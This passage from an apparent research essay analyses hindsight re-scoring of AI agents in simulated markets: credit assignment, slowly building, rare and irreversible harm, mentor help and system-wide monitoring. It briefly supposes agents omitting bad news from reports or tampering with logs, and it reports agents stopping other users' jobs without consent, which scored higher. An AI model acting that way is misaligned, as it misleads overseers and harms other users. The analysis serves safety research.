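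One possible reason is that the training is varied. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because pleasing the grader scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. Such measurements could help test these arguments.

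A trait can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depends only on an action's quality. A second trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no action showed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was. By the same logic, a buyer's habit of leaving bad news out of its reports could spread if it usually accompanied well-scored contracts, even if the evaluator never scored the reports.

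Neither the o3 experiments nor the Apollo framework tests hindsight re-scoring. To test it directly, researchers could train similar agents on immediate, forecast or retrospective scores, give each agent a way to alter the log, and count how often it did so.

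## What can re-scoring guarantee about long-run systemic risk?

Even if an agent doesn't tamper with the records, hindsight re-scoring can reliably discourage a harmful action only under four conditions. The harm must appear in the record within the window, and the evaluator must attribute it to the right action. The agent must face the same kind of choice often enough for luck to average out. Both the agent and the system around it must survive the harm.

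Re-scoring is a form of Monte Carlo learning if all four hold, the scores match the true returns on average, and the policy trains on actions it has just sampled. By the standard result for policy gradients, a small enough update then raises the expected return on average. In the original contract example, the agent would come to prefer the secure contract. The systems of Hong and colleagues and of Luo don't fully qualify, because their scores don't have to follow the return and another model chooses among the policy's proposals.

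A repair usually has to work more than once. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents that repair a mistake and store the lesson. A successful repair still worked at the second encounter with the same task in 76.9% of cases, and through the third in 67.3%. Without the method, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%.

The guarantee covers one agent's average measured return. Systemic risk also depends on what other agents do, and on harms that build up slowly, happen rarely or can't be undone.

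### Harm that builds up slowly

Luo's simulated supply chain includes an equation for how risk spreads between firms:

Rᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − ρ)Rᵢ(t) + Σ wⱼᵢ × max(0, Rⱼ(t) − τ)

Here Rᵢ(t) is firm i's risk at step t, and ρ is the recovery rate, the share of that risk that disappears at each step. The sum covers firm i's suppliers. Each supplier j passes on only the part of its risk above the threshold τ, multiplied by wⱼᵢ, which measures how much firm i depends on supplier j.

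The equation has no term for risk that a firm's own actions create, so this example assumes that each action adds 8 units. With ρ = 0.1 and τ = 30, a firm that starts at zero has a risk of 8, 15.2, 21.7, 27.5 and 32.8 after its first five steps. It has no risk to pass on to other firms until the fifth step, when its total first exceeds τ. An evaluator with a three-step window looks back after step 3, finds no damage at any other firm and approves all three actions.

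Those three actions account for 17.6 of the 32.8 units at step 5, more than half. Leaving out any one of the five actions would have kept the risk below 30 at that point. Luo's algorithm never revisits the first three, whereas Hong and colleagues' version could still lower their rewards in a later round.

Re-scoring may come too late to stop risk from growing. Suppose two firms supply each other, both with a weight of 0.5, and both add 8 units of risk per step. After step 6, each has a risk of 38.9. Above 37.5, each firm receives more risk from the other than it loses through recovery, so the risk keeps growing even if both stop adding to it. If they had stopped after step 5, the risk would have died away. With a three-step window, the first bad verdict comes after step 6, when stopping is no longer enough.

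Lengthening the window doesn't solve the problem in general. If a single firm adds 4 units per step, its risk crosses the threshold at step 14. At 3.1 units, it crosses at step 33, after Luo's 30-step simulations end. At 3 units or fewer, it never crosses, because the risk levels off at ten times the amount added per step.

### Harm with several causes

When several firms contribute to a failure, the evaluator has to decide how much to charge each one. A common tool is the difference reward, which *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines as

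Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Agent i's reward is Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where G is the outcome for the whole system, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same without agent i's contribution. Agent i's action doesn't affect G(z₋ᵢ), so any change in that action that raises Dᵢ raises G(z) by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

Suppose a market of five firms fails, at a cost of 100, whenever three or more of them sign cheap contracts, and four do. Removing any one of the four would leave three, and the market would still fail, so each firm's difference reward includes no penalty for the failure.

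| Firms with cheap contracts | Loss to the market | Charge per signer, difference reward | Charge per signer, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The zero is correct for a firm that switches to the secure contract alone, since its immediate reward would fall from 8 to 5 without saving the market. Two firms that switched together would save it, but the difference reward measures the effect of only one firm's change at a time.

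Averaging over many seasons helps as long as the firms vary their choices. A firm's choice decides the outcome when exactly two of the other four sign cheap contracts. If each of the four signs one half the time, this happens in 37.5% of seasons, and the average charge for a cheap contract is 37.5. If each signs one 95% of the time, the average charge is only 1.4, less than the 3 that the firm gains from the contract. The signal against the dangerous choice therefore almost disappears when nearly every firm makes it.

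The evaluator also has to choose a default action to replace the missing one, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this choice can be hard. If firms usually sign the cheap contract and the evaluator uses that as the default, it compares the cheap contract with itself, so the charge for signing it is always zero.

### Sharing the blame

The simplest remedy is to give every firm the full penalty of 100. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses such a shared reward as its baseline. The shared penalty falls on the firm that signed the secure contract as well as the other four. A firm's choice changes its penalty only when that choice decides the outcome, so on average a shared penalty favours the same choices as the difference reward, but with more noise.

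Penalizing only the firms with cheap contracts gives each of them a reason to switch, but the evaluator must already know that cheap contracts caused the failure, which credit assignment was supposed to establish.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a firm's effect over every order in which the firms could have signed:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

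The sum runs over every group C that leaves out firm i. N is the number of firms, |C| is the size of the group, and v is the outcome if only that group signs. When four firms sign cheap contracts, the third signing causes the market to fail. Each firm is third in a quarter of the possible signing orders, so each pays 25. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains that agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent with no effect gets zero, and the shares add up to the total.

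Under the Shapley value, a firm that switches alone avoids a charge of 25 and gives up 3, so its score rises by 22. The market is 3 worse off until a second firm switches, after which the market no longer fails. The Shapley value therefore lacks the difference reward's guarantee that a better score means a better outcome for the system, but in this case the lack of that guarantee allows the firms to avoid the failure. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies the Shapley value to training language models to reason, where it divides credit equally between answers that use the same approach.

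The main drawback is the amount of computation. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) calculates exact values for three agents, which takes seven evaluations, one for each possible group. Five firms would need 31 evaluations, and thirty would need more than a billion. Sampling only some of the orders in which firms could join takes less computation but adds noise. Each evaluation also requires an estimate of what the market would have done if only the firms in that group had signed, and nobody has observed that for most groups. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) adds that agents often can't see the long-term payoff of their own contributions.

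### Helpful actions that nobody sees

An agent can also prevent harm in ways that others don't notice, for example by leaving scarce stock for another firm. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied this with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 if both doors open. To earn the further 1, the first agent has to drop the key after using it, but the second can't tell whether another agent left the key there or nobody had touched it.

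All nine learning methods tested, including COMA, which builds on difference rewards, ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When the agents also received their own last action as an input, those trained with a plain policy gradient method began to succeed, though unreliably, while the more specialised methods still failed. Adding a correction that an agent can calculate from its own policy made the policy gradient method's results more consistent.

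The agents were small networks in a grid world and had no way to discuss the key. An evaluator with both agents' logs could see which one dropped it and raise that agent's score, although Malenfant and Richards didn't test this. In a market, each firm usually keeps its own log, so an evaluator at one firm, like the agents in the grid world, couldn't see what the other agents did.

### Separate agents, worse results

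Language-model agents run into related problems without further training. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each agent served a different user. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes.

In the budget setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

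| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams often did less. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, the share that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. An evaluator that scored each agent on its own user's jobs would have no reason to penalise an agent for failing to set priorities for the group.

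Scoring the group's result would create a different problem, because training on that score could encourage agents to interfere with other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

Changing how the agents were organised helped more reliably than extra communication alone. In the budget setting, adding a coordinator to direct the other agents improved the result at every team size. For teams of four and eight, instructing the agents to rank jobs by value worked better than adding a coordinator. In group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading a message another agent had already sent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus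 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the user's request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check.

The study measured ordinary coordination failures, not market collapse, and didn't train any agents on retrospective scores. But it shows that a group can do badly even when each agent is competent and serves its own user, so judging agents one at a time is a poor test of the whole system.

### Harm too rare to appear in the record

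If an action causes a catastrophe with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n clean trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the next 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

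Suppose each trial of a contract earns 8 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss of 20,000. The contract's true average is 8 − 20 = −12, but after 3,000 trials without a loss, its average retrospective score is 8, even though the evaluator scored every trial correctly.

Rewards in the systems of Hong and colleagues and of Luo cannot fall below −1, which makes this worse. If the contract gets 0.7 in 999 seasons and −1 in the season with the catastrophe, its average reward is 0.698. Training would continue to favour it even after the catastrophe.

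For systemic risk, the number of independent trials is usually much smaller than the number of contracts. If 100 firms trade for 30 years without a market-wide crash, they have 3,000 firm-years of experience but only 30 years of evidence about the market. The upper bound on the risk of a crash is about 10% a year. Training also changes the agents' behaviour, so the early years may be weak evidence about the current policy.

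### Harm that can't be undone

Learning from hindsight needs a survivor. A company that goes bankrupt after one contract can't use the retrospective score to choose the next.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) expresses the chance of surviving t steps as a product:

P(survival) = (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − εₜ₋₁)

Each ε is the probability of entering an irreversible state at that step. If ε stays at 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 5% chance of surviving 3,000. Resetting the agent at the end of each episode limits the danger in training, but a real market has no reset. The agent can survive indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every step, the chance of never entering an irreversible state is 81%. But the agent would have to reduce the risk without first experiencing the harm.

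The convergence guarantee for Q-learning doesn't help here, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment. They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. For a capable agent, losing that ability would mean a severe loss of capacity. The proof assumes that the agent can't find a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Optimality is also a weak guarantee, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

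### Asking before acting

An agent can avoid some of this danger by asking a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first shows that, without further restrictions on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

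They then proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help at a rate that falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. In its example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes the two, no learning rule can guarantee the right choice. Re-scoring would identify the wrong action only after the agent had taken it.

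Their agent follows its own policy in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. The proof needs several assumptions:

- An action that the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.
- The agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are.
- The agent observes everything relevant about its situation.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

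The agent also only learns to match the mentor, so a mentor who signs dangerous contracts will teach it to do the same. The number of questions can still be very large. If a situation has n measured features, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which is about 530,000 for ten features and a million steps, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues describe the algorithm as "not ready for practical usage".

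*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a different kind of agent, which keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates how likely each one is. It takes the most likely models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. When the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks the mentor.

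There is a proof that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it, although the mentor still might. The designers don't have to define the event in advance. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever, so past data can't count against it. If the pessimism parameter β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps taking this model into account and avoids the event.

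After 3,000 contracts without a catastrophe, a hindsight evaluator can give only good scores, whereas the pessimistic agent still treats an unprecedented collapse as possible. But the theorem doesn't cover kinds of events that have happened before, such as ordinary shortages, and hindsight is more useful for those.

The assumptions are again strong. The real world must be among the agent's models, the models must be rich enough to represent the event, and the mentor must be trustworthy. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If the agent initially gives the true model a weight of 1% and the catastrophe model a tenth of that, β must be at least 0.99999 for the bound to guarantee 99% safety. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that takes too much computation to run except with very simple models.

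### Limits, simulation and monitoring

Re-scoring therefore needs safeguards that work before the harm occurs. In the risk-spreading example, a limit of 3 units per step keeps every firm below the threshold without hindsight. In the five-firm market, a limit of two cheap contracts prevents the failure. No single firm can enforce this limit, so a regulator or the market's operator would have to allocate the contracts.

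Limits also block some safe actions. For example, one firm could add 8 units for four steps and then stop without crossing the threshold. Someone also has to know where to set the limits. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the closest earlier methods for learning an unknown safety limit assume that the agent starts with a safe policy, observes the penalty for breaking the limit and returns periodically to its starting point. All three assumptions may fail for a company in a live market.

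A simulator can provide the resets, so an agent can cause a collapse, receive a bad score and try again. The simulator can also make rare events common. If a 1-in-1,000 crash occurs in half of the simulated seasons, the trainer can give each crash a weight of 0.002 and each other season a weight of 1.998, which restores the true odds. This works only for crashes that the designers know how to simulate.

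The simulator also has to show the range of possible outcomes, not just the average. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner that predicts only the average future can't avoid an irreversible outcome. Suppose a firm needs 40 units of stock to survive, and its supplier delivers 100 units in half of all seasons and none in the rest. The average delivery is 50, so the plan looks safe, but the firm has a 50% chance of failing each season.

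Monitoring has to cover the whole system, because no single firm's log shows that four firms have signed cheap contracts or that two firms are passing risk back and forth. The monitor also needs the authority to act on what it finds. In the two-firm example, it can prevent the runaway growth by stopping both firms after step 5, but not after step 6.

Monitoring and re-scoring could help each other most with near misses. Plaut and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover learning from bad but not catastrophic experiences, such as serious but survivable food poisoning. In the two-firm example, an evaluator that treats any risk above 20 as a near miss could lower the scores of the first three actions at step 3, while there is still time to stop. But someone would have to choose that warning level in advance and measure the risk before it spreads.
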